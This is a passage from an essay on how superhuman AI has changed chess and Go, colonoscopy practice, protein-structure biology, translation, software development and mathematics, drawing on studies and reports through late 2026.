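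FIDE has a much smaller online presence than Chess.com. Vox Markets' *World Chess surpasses 1 million users, appoints ex-Chess.com design lead* describes the first million registrations on FIDE's official platform as a milestone, but Chess.com has about 250 times as many. Chess.com also has wealthy backers. The investment firm General Atlantic bought a stake in 2022, and in 2026 the private-equity firm CVC agreed to invest on undisclosed terms.

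FIDE still awards the grandmaster title and decides who can play for the classical world championship. But it has adopted some of its rivals' ideas. It now has a championship that combines three time limits, and it is helping to run the next Fischer random championship. Engines took over judging moves, but companies and their investors have gained some of the power to decide which kinds of chess people watch.

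### Whether engines caused the boom

In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford writes that chess boomed after Deep Blue's victory, and concludes that performance alone doesn't give an activity its meaning. The boom refutes the prediction that people will abandon a game once machines surpass them, but it doesn't show that machines helped cause the boom. The dates are some evidence against a direct effect.

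The table combines Chess.com's own milestones, from *Chess Stats* and *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, with those in *How AI Transformed Chess*. The monthly figures are averages, and the early ones are rough because some milestones are dated only by year.

| Period | Growth in members | New members a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 1 to 10 million | 0.2 million |
| 2014–2017 | 10 to 20 million | 0.3 million |
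| 2017–June 2020 | 20 to 35 million | 0.4 million |
| June 2020–December 2022 | 35 to 100 million | 2.2 million |
| December 2022–February 2026 | 100 to 250 million | 3.9 million |

The number of new members per month rose about fivefold after June 2020. By then machines had been better than people at chess for more than twenty years, and broadcasts had shown the evaluation bar for six years. The new developments were the pandemic, which kept people at home, and *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix series about a chess prodigy that came out in October 2020.

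But Chess.com was gaining five million members a month in early 2026, which lockdowns and one series can't explain. CVC, an investor, credits the series, chess creators and viral social media posts in its announcement. CVC is not a neutral source, but its explanation fits the timing of the growth better than the rise of engines does.

Engines did contribute in less direct ways, and the boom would probably have been smaller without them. Chess.com uses them to review members' games and to provide practice opponents. One of these, a nearly unbeatable cat character called Mittens that taunted players, went viral during a surge in membership in January 2023. Streamers also rely on engines to explain elite games minutes after they end.

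Poker had a similar boom in the early 2000s without superhuman programs. Television producers began showing viewers the players' hidden cards, and online poker sites gave those viewers somewhere to play. Like the evaluation bar, the hidden cards let the audience know more than the players did. Libratus did not beat professionals at no-limit hold'em until 2017. Go has had superhuman engines and win-rate displays since about 2017 without a comparable boom. So superhuman engines seem to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a game to become popular. To measure what the evaluation bar contributes, Chess.com could hide it from a random half of its viewers and compare how long each group keeps watching.

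### Why Go did not grow the same way

Professional Go in Korea depends increasingly on the state. 정 (2026), in *[단독] 바둑에 9년간 300억 정부 예산 투입…성과는 ‘깜깜이’[국비로 놓은 돌]*, reports that private sponsorship is shrinking and that the government gave the two national Go organisations 26.15 billion won between 2019 and 2026. The legal basis for this funding is a 2018 law proposed by Cho Hun-hyun, a former champion turned member of parliament. The income is not secure, since the government cut it by 60 percent in 2024, to 1.54 billion won, then raised it to a record 3.9 billion the next year. Shin Jin-seo's record winnings are therefore a poor guide to how the rest of the profession is doing.

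Korea is also losing its only university department of Go, which Myongji University opened in 1997. Lee Tae-hee (2024) reports in *Closure of Myongji University's Go department will proceed, Seoul High Court says* that the department had about 100 students and places for 20 new ones a year. The university stopped admitting students to the department from 2025, citing declining interest in Go and its own financial difficulties. Graduates had become teachers, journalists and broadcasters, and some had taught abroad.

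In November 2026, Go organisations in Japan were raising money from the public for the fourth time to train players (Nihon Ki-in notice, 2026). Japan's annual leisure survey recorded more than ten million Go players in the early 1980s but only two or three million by the mid-2010s. Most of that decline came before AlphaGo. Estimates for China vary too much with the definition of a player to show a trend.

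One reason for the decline is that there are fewer children. The number of pupils in South Korean schools has fallen from 9.9 million to 5.07 million since 1980, according to The Korea Times' *Over 4000 schools shut down nationwide as student numbers plunge* (2025). Even if the same share of children learned Go, there would be only about half as many beginners. People in Seoul seem to associate the game with the old. When a district planned to remove the Go and Korean chess tables from Tapgol Park, critics saw this as an attempt to drive out older people, according to KIHASA's *Window on Korean Society* (2026).

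Shogi gained a large new audience in Japan even though it draws on the same falling number of children as Go. Machines surpassed Japan's best players of both games at about the same time. But shogi had Fujii Sota, who turned professional at 14, won his first 29 games and by 2023 held all eight major titles. The new audience came to watch him, with an engine's win rate on the screen. Go had its own surge of young Japanese players around 2000, thanks to the comic *Hikaru no Go*. A star or a popular story seems to affect a game's popularity more than whether machines are stronger.

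Chess also had advantages over Go. People around the world already knew the rules, and a huge English-language website already existed when they became curious. Checkmate is easy for a beginner to understand, whereas a game of Go often ends when both players agree that neither can gain anything more.

AI may still have done Go some harm. Repetitive openings could bore spectators, and a company that sponsored Go players as the world's greatest strategists has less reason to do so now. But these effects are hard to separate from a decline that was already under way.

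### Who gained access

Go professionals improve partly by analysing games together, so players outside the best study groups are at a disadvantage. Digital Watch reports that elite male training circles historically excluded women, who have used AI to catch up. Women can now study at home using KataGo, a program that plays better than any of the men in those circles.

In November 2022, Choi Jeong reached the final of the Samsung Cup, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. She was the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament open to men and women. Digital Watch writes that several women have reached such finals, but names none.

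Choi was already among the strongest women in the world before superhuman engines became public, so she might have reached a final without them. Rui Naiwei, who had no such engines, reached the semi-finals of another major international tournament in 1992 and won one of Korea's main open titles in 2000. A better test would use existing records of all professional games to compare how often women beat men of the same age before and after 2017.

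In a July 2026 lecture reported in 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해”* (2026), Lee Sedol said that the gap between Go players had widened because the top professionals use AI better. In the data on opening moves from 2015 to 2019, however, the weakest professionals improved slightly more than the strongest. Both could be true if everyone can learn openings from an engine but only the best can work out what its later moves are for. Women could also have caught up with men of similar talent while the very best players pulled away from everyone else.

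Having an engine also gives less of an advantage once everyone has one. Griffin writes that competing professionally without AI is now essentially impossible. KataGo is free, but it needs a good graphics card and someone with time to use it.

Early chess computers helped players in countries with few tournaments more than players elsewhere. Today such players can also find human opponents of their own strength online within seconds. Young champions still need more than an engine. Gukesh's coach, Vishnu Prasanna, has said that he kept him away from engines until Gukesh was about as strong as a grandmaster.

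### Teachers and storytellers

Chess pupils used to rely on a teacher to tell them which move was best. They can now find out from a free engine, so teachers have to offer something else, such as explaining the move, choosing what a pupil should study next or noticing that the pupil has stopped thinking.

Some coaching is becoming automated too. *The Board Report* states that a million people already use Chess.com's new automated coaches. The company planned to give new users in India a coach modelled on the former world champion Viswanathan Anand. Famous players can lend their names to programs that teach millions, but this doesn't help local teachers who charge by the hour.

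Human teachers can also reach more pupils by selling recorded courses. The number of active users on Chess.com's course platforms more than doubled in a year, and a course by the grandmaster Aman Hambleton became its best seller in three years. But users studied no more lines of play in total than the year before, so the average user studied about 57 percent fewer. Many of the new users may only have been trying out the courses.

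The economist David Autor argues, in Stafford's summary, that the effect on such jobs depends on which part of the work a machine takes over. If it takes over the unskilled part, the remaining work requires more expertise and may pay better. If it takes over the skilled part, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Cash registers, for example, did the adding up, so shops could hire cashiers who were bad at arithmetic.

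Chess commentary fits the second case. Anicker describes a new kind of commentator who is not a particularly strong player but uses an engine to find the turning points of a game and tells its story well. Grandmasters who comment on games now compete with them for viewers, and their greater knowledge of chess gives them only a limited advantage. Pay could still rise if the audience grows faster than the number of commentators, as it may have done since 2020.

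Chess and Go pupils who only want correct answers no longer need a teacher, but those who want explanations and encouragement still might. Nobody seems to have measured how many teachers have lost income since engines became free, or how many have found new pupils online.

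## Fields valued for their results: medicine, proteins, translation and software

A practice is performer-valued if people care that a human does it, and result-valued if they care mainly about the output. A chess pupil with a free engine may still pay for lessons because they like learning from a person, but hardly anyone would choose a less accurate cancer scan for that reason. Anicker makes the same distinction in different words when he compares chess with radiology. Chess fans care about the players partly because they know the players care about winning and losing. Nobody thinks an engine minds losing, even if people say it "wants" to win. Anicker suggests that people may keep their place in art, sport, religion, friendship and love for the same reason. He expects this to be much harder in fields that others value for their output.

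One way to classify a practice is to ask whether people would mind if a machine produced exactly the same result and, if so, how much worse a result they would accept to have a human do it. The distinction is a matter of degree. Chess fans accept moves far worse than an engine's. A patient might choose a human surgeon if 1.1 percent of the surgeon's operations went wrong, compared with 1 percent of a machine's, but probably not if the surgeon's figure were 3 percent.

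People can also value one part of a job for its result and another for who does it. Patients may not care who performs their surgery but still want a person to explain the risks and answer for the outcome. An adult learning the rules of the road wants to pass the test, while the parents of a six-year-old want their child to learn but also want a teacher who knows and likes the child. Readers of a translated novel may care a great deal that a human wrote it, yet be unable to name the translator. They value the translation for its result, but for the original writing it matters to them who did it.

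The people who do a job may value it differently from the people who pay for it. A radiologist may love reading scans, but that gives a hospital no reason to prefer the radiologist's reading to a better one. Practitioners' preferences matter more where they choose their own work, as many scientists do.

### Finding polyps with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI programs analyse the video and mark possible polyps on the screen. Doctors measure success mainly by the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

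Those trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, so they don't show that the program is better than the doctor, who still steers the camera and decides what to remove. In Anicker's terms, colonoscopy has reached hybridisation, where people with AI can get better results than people without it, but machines have not surpassed the doctors.

The size of the benefit also varies. In the Danish trial *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of examinations with AI and 46.6 percent without it. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, which covers about 17,600 examinations, reports a smaller difference, with rates of 29.5 percent with AI and 27.3 percent without. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny. Doctors found advanced adenomas,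 which are more dangerous, about equally often with and without AI.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. Budzyń and colleagues looked for it at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the program was on or off, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with similar ones done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, while doctors got used to the program. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

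Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on AI. In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when a program was also detecting polyps, which could explain the fall.

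If the doctors did lose skill, some trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI. After the clinics introduced AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with it, 2.9 points more than without it. But even with AI, they found adenomas less often than they had before its introduction.

That low figure is also a reason to suspect another cause. If the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen whether the program was on or off. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and people under 60 had adenomas less than half as often as older people.

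Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. But they split patients into only two age groups, divided at 60, and didn't know why about a third of the patients had come. The doctors may also have hurried when the number of patients rose, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

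### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested whether a loss of skill lasts. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

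| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards, their detection rate was still higher than at the start, but mainly because doctors who had found more polyps from the beginning performed most of the later examinations. The difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed.

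The two studies are compatible because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less attentive while they expect help and recover when that help is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing measurable from AI, so they may never have relied on it.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp afterwards, compared with before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the low end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. A better test would introduce AI at randomly chosen clinics and have all the doctors perform some examinations without it, in the same months and on similar patients.

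Doctors have kept much of the authority to judge quality in this field. The program marks where to look, the doctor decides whether to remove the growth, and a pathologist checks under a microscope whether it is an adenoma. If the program marks a harmless fold of tissue, the doctor can ignore the mark.

Clinicians in acute care describe AI in similar terms in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. An intensive-care doctor thinks it should be "an extension of our physical exam", like ultrasound but used with more caution. A nurse says that nothing can replace a nurse's "hands and body". The doctor also admits to examining patients less well than earlier generations did, and thinks younger colleagues' skills have declined further. Tests and scanners therefore probably began to displace some of these skills before AI did.

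### What AlphaFold2 did better than experts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and its function depends on the shape the chain folds into. Structural biologists traditionally work out that shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, using patterns in related proteins from other organisms.

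Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, describe the contest that established how good AlphaFold was. Every two years, teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Judges score each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly according to the share of amino acids it places close enough to their true positions. The judges had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Through 2016, the best teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 nearly 90 in 2020.

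AlphaFold2 surpassed the people who predicted protein structures by other means. It was nearly as accurate as experiments and far faster. Experimenters had published about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s. DeepMind released 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

### What structural biologists did next

Hill and Stein found that experimenters continued to solve protein structures at almost the same rate after July 2021 and published as many papers about them, including in leading journals. They found little sign that experimenters were turning to the proteins AlphaFold2 predicts badly, but they cite a study by Qian in which researchers moved away from well-predicted proteins, especially those that few other scientists needed.

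Many experimenters changed how they worked out protein structures after AlphaFold2. Turning X-ray measurements into a structure is easier when researchers can start from the known shape of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. Unusual proteins had no such starting point, but researchers can now use AlphaFold2's prediction. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that, for proteins without a solved relative, the chance that researchers used a starting structure rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the study period, more than half of the structures for such proteins began from an AlphaFold prediction.

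Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report a larger effect: researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than researchers doing ordinary structural biology. If half the field had adopted it and gained that much, total output would have risen by nearly a quarter, unless everyone else slowed down. Hill and Stein found hardly any rise. Part of the difference probably comes from who chose to use AlphaFold2. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers, but Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive biologists were more likely to adopt it. DeepMind also supported Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's study, which the Innovation Growth Lab describes as an independent assessment.

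The clearest change was in which proteins scientists studied. Before AlphaFold2, only 8 percent of the 570,000 proteins in a database of the most important ones had an experimental structure. Predictions added little to what biologists knew about these proteins, but a lot to what they knew about the rest. Hill and Stein therefore compared the two groups before and after July 2021, leaving out papers that reported structures. Research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one.

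This is a shift in attention and does not necessarily mean more research overall. If papers on unsolved proteins rose by 10 percent and papers on solved ones fell by 10 percent, the ratio of unsolved to solved would rise by about 22 percent (1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22). *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release.

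Go professionals converged on fewer corner sequences after engines arrived, while biologists spread out to study a wider range of proteins. The two groups have different incentives. A professional who copies the best opening wins just as many games if others copy it too, but a biologist gets little credit for repeating a discovery. Biologists also have many proteins left to study.

Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This allowed the team to propose that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that Bouncer recognises, and they then tested the idea in experiments. The prediction removed one of several obstacles and gave the team more work to do. Hill and Stein found no comparable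 increase in early drug research on proteins with newly predicted structures, perhaps because scientists first have to learn what these proteins do.

### Who decides whether a structure is right

Experiments have remained the standard for protein structures. According to Berkeley Lab, an international team that compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data concluded that the predictions are "exceptionally useful hypotheses" but that experiments are still essential for confirming the details. Many proteins move between several shapes, but AlphaFold tends to give only the dominant one, according to *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026), from the Austrian science institute ISTA. Researchers there and elsewhere therefore use experimental data to steer its predictions.

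Hill and Stein point out that many experimenters have tenure and may prefer to continue the work they trained for, even where a prediction would be good enough. The public that pays for structural biology would then value it for its results, while the people who decide which experiments to do would also value doing the work themselves. The steady number of experiments therefore does not prove that science still needs them all.

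Observers at the 2020 contest described shock and denial, but Alex Bronstein, one of the ISTA researchers, later talked about new ambitions. Biologists used to explain gaps in their structures by saying that part of the protein was "flexible". Bronstein told AIhub (2026) that this no longer satisfied his team, which wants to answer "all the questions that crystallographers couldn't answer in the past". He helps develop the new methods, so he may be more enthusiastic than someone who spent thirty years growing crystals.

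### Correcting a machine's translation

Machines translate far faster and more cheaply than people do, but it is harder to establish whether they translate better. Some automatic scores measure how closely a translation matches one that a human made earlier, so a machine can lose marks for choosing a better phrase than the human did. In chess, the machine is the standard instead, and a human loses accuracy by departing from the engine's choices. In a fairer test of translation, bilingual judges compare versions without knowing who or what produced them. The result will depend on the languages and the text, since translating a poem is very different from translating a washing-machine manual.

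Many translators now correct a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, a job known as post-editing. Their hourly income rises only if the extra speed more than makes up for the lower price per word. Suppose a translator charges 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, earning $40. If the client pays 5 cents a word for post-editing and the translator can correct 700 words an hour, hourly income falls to $35. At 900 words an hour it would rise to $45, but the client would have to send more than twice as much text to fill the same hours. A serious mistake, such as a missing "not", can also be hard to notice in a fluent draft, so careful post-editing may save less time than the client expects.

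Post-editing may also change a translator's skill. Someone who always reads the machine's sentence first gets less practice at thinking of their own, like a Go player who looks at the engine's move before choosing one. Researchers could test this by having translators regularly translate short passages without help over several years, then asking judges to compare the results.

Translators can reasonably disagree about whether post-editing, or correcting a machine's translation, is still the same job. A contract translator who sees the work as preventing costly misunderstandings may consider it the old job with a new tool. A literary translator who enjoys finding the right rhythm for a sentence may feel that the best part is now automated and only the proofreading is left. Readers who don't mind who translated their novel won't do much to protect the part that translator enjoys.

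### Twice as many code changes

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague checks before they become part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

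The average active developer at one company made 21.2 code submissions a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. These figures measure the amount of work, not whether AI programs better than the best humans. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, as it set no limit on what developers could spend on it.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods put the average gain at about 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Developers gained much less in code from before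 2022 than in newer code.

People can meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. That is unlikely here because the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, though AI can write more lines than a job needs. He and his colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the value of the extra code.

The larger change was in who checked the work. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Because the total had also grown, roughly nine times as many pull requests had no human review. Human reviewers commented on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39, and many simply clicked to approve.

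The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is somewhat reassuring. But developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem with it, so this figure wouldn't include code that works today but will be hard to repair in three years.

### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent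 and the number of releases, or versions ready for use, by 30 percent.

The researchers' explanation is that code is useful only in combination with human work such as reviewing it and deciding what to release. They estimate how easily one can replace the other with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.25 here. A value near zero means that extra code is almost useless without extra human effort. In a simplified version of their model, with equal weight on both,

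output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where code, effort and output all start at 1. The power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises to about 1.21. Even with unlimited code, it can't rise above 1.26. In this model, companies gain much more once machines can take over the later steps too.

Counting releases may understate the gain, since each release could contain more improvements than before. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers were publishing more new apps, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Users have limited time and may take a while to discover good apps. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

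In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Demirer says developers report doing "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". He and his colleagues cite interview studies in which frequent users treat AI as a collaborator. They also cite researchers who warn that developers understand AI-written code less well and feel less responsible for it. The experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant learned less about a new software library makes that warning more credible. We can learn little from speed and volume about whether people who enjoyed writing code by hand still enjoy the job.

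### How these fields differ from chess and Go

Chess and Go tournaments ban engines, so players have to keep their own skills and quickly find out if they lose them. Most hospitals and software companies have no similar test unless they create one. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. This practice takes time and, in medicine, may mean worse care for some patients unless doctors use recorded cases. It is most worthwhile while people still have to correct the machine. If doctors' corrections only made the results worse, their ability to work alone would matter to patients mainly when the machine broke down.

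Engines also gained authority in chess partly because players had nothing better to check them against. Pathologists can examine a polyp and experimenters can test a protein, so a machine can be extremely useful in these fields without being the final authority. But independent checks take time. The software company handed much of its reviewing to AI when there were too many changes for its reviewers to handle, although nobody had shown that the AI reviewers were better. Chess commentators had begun deferring to the evaluation bar under similar time pressure.

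Lee Sedol's sense of loss has no clear equivalent among the doctors, biologists and programmers in these studies. Biologists had wanted structures mainly to find out what proteins do, so AlphaFold2 left them with plenty to discover, whereas for Lee, finding a new way to play was itself the goal. The difference may also arise because reporters asked Lee what Go still meant to him, while researchers asked clinicians whether they trusted AI and measured how much code programmers produced.

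## Mathematics in 2026

A large part of what many mathematicians want from their work is to make discoveries themselves, so they have more in common with Lee Sedol than with the biologists who use AlphaFold2. In the second half of 2026, AI programs began making many of those discoveries first. The evidence on how mathematicians have responded is only months old, whereas chess players have lived with superior engines for decades.

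### What machines had proved by December

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how far the estimate can be from the true count. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

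Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found a proof with the company's model Claude. Three months earlier, a research version of Claude had tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, though it improved a known result in the process, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how much work certain calculations need. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With 20 rows, both formulas have about 2.4 billion billion terms. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant, and the new proofs show that the permanent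 has no comparable one. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof establishes that the number of additions and multiplications for a table with n rows must grow at least as fast as

n^(c · (log n)^(1/3))

where c is a fixed positive number. An efficient method has a fixed exponent, as in n³, but this exponent keeps rising as the table gets bigger.

These results were a few among many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four. AI found some of the recent solutions by itself, and people found others with a lot of help from AI.

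### Whether machines have surpassed people at proving

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000. OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372, or about 234 problems, as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. The full solutions amount to about 6 percent of the problems attempted.

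A machine that has surpassed the experts could still have a score this low, because the experts had solved none of these problems. A list of open problems is also a biased test, since it leaves out everything people have already solved. Suppose mathematicians can solve 800 of 1,000 problems and a machine can solve 300, including 20 of the 200 that the mathematicians can't. On those 200 open problems, the machine scores 10 percent and the mathematicians score zero, although the mathematicians are much better overall.

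Comparing rates, as djbinder does, avoids some of this bias. Mathematicians were still working on the 100 famous problems and had never solved more than four of them in a year. By that measure, machines have surpassed people at solving well-known open problems. A fairer test would give newly written questions to mathematicians and machines at the same time.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same 68 problems under the same conditions. They were responding to a lasting difficulty that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, described in a 2026 lecture they quote: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The problems came from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were unsolved in August 2026. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved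 none. OpenAI has since released a stronger version, so the score is already out of date.

About a fifth of the recent AI results are counterexamples, single cases that prove a conjecture false. A computer can sometimes find these by trying huge numbers of candidates, so the results would be easier to play down if most were of this kind. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent.

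An old puzzle also counts against this idea. It asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used an arrangement of 1,581 points to show that at least five colours are needed.

In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) explains how OpenAI's model raised the known minimum number of colours to six. The model first showed that if five colours were enough, a more orderly five-colouring would also exist, and then showed that no such colouring exists. Gasarch had initially assumed that the model had searched for a larger arrangement. Mathematicians had studied orderly colourings before, but nobody had used them to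 settle the question for all colourings.

People may still be able to improve on the machine's work, so mathematics has probably not crossed the contribution threshold. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His account can't show whether Claude would have found the proof without him.

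Nobody knows how far this progress will go. The biggest problem still open is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think the answer is no, but proving it would require showing that every possible efficient method fails. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow sees no good way to start. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he predicts that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

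A reader replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years of research in months, so Fortnow is in effect predicting that people would have failed for centuries. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, won't guess whether a proof will come tomorrow or in a year (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

### Choosing questions, explaining and building theories

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, explain results to one another and invent concepts that open up new subjects. In August, Timothy Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models were not yet better than everyone at every aspect of mathematics, because they work so fast that if they were, there would have been a flood of results. Two months later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, so the argument no longer works well for proving. It may still apply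 to these other parts of the job, because the manuscripts answered questions that people had asked.

AI programs have begun to judge which questions matter. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. The ranking also partly repeats human opinion, because one criterion is how famous a problem already is. Leech and colleagues use the list to judge OpenAI's release, which includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems. AI judgments therefore already influence which AI results look impressive. But thinking of a good new question is harder than ranking existing ones, and there is little evidence about how well machines do it.

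Machines have often explained their results badly. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to find even slightly better approximate solutions than standard methods give. OpenAI's October release included a proof. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. OpenAI's Astra then helped her by gathering the claims she needed from different parts of the paper. A model can apparently answer an expert's questions about a proof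 better than it can write the proof up.

It is too early to say whether machines can build theories. Moshkovitz writes that the proof contains a "completely new bizarre code", so AI can create new mathematical objects. It also reuses human ideas in unexpected places. Roman Sauer found his favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. A theory is valuable when other people use it for problems its inventor never considered. Researchers could measure this by counting how many papers in 2030 rely on concepts that first appeared in an AI proof.

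### How a proof checker differs from an engine

KataGo's win rates come without explanation, so Go professionals accept them mainly because the program plays so well. Mathematicians don't have to trust a proof's author in this way, because they can check the reasoning in the proof.

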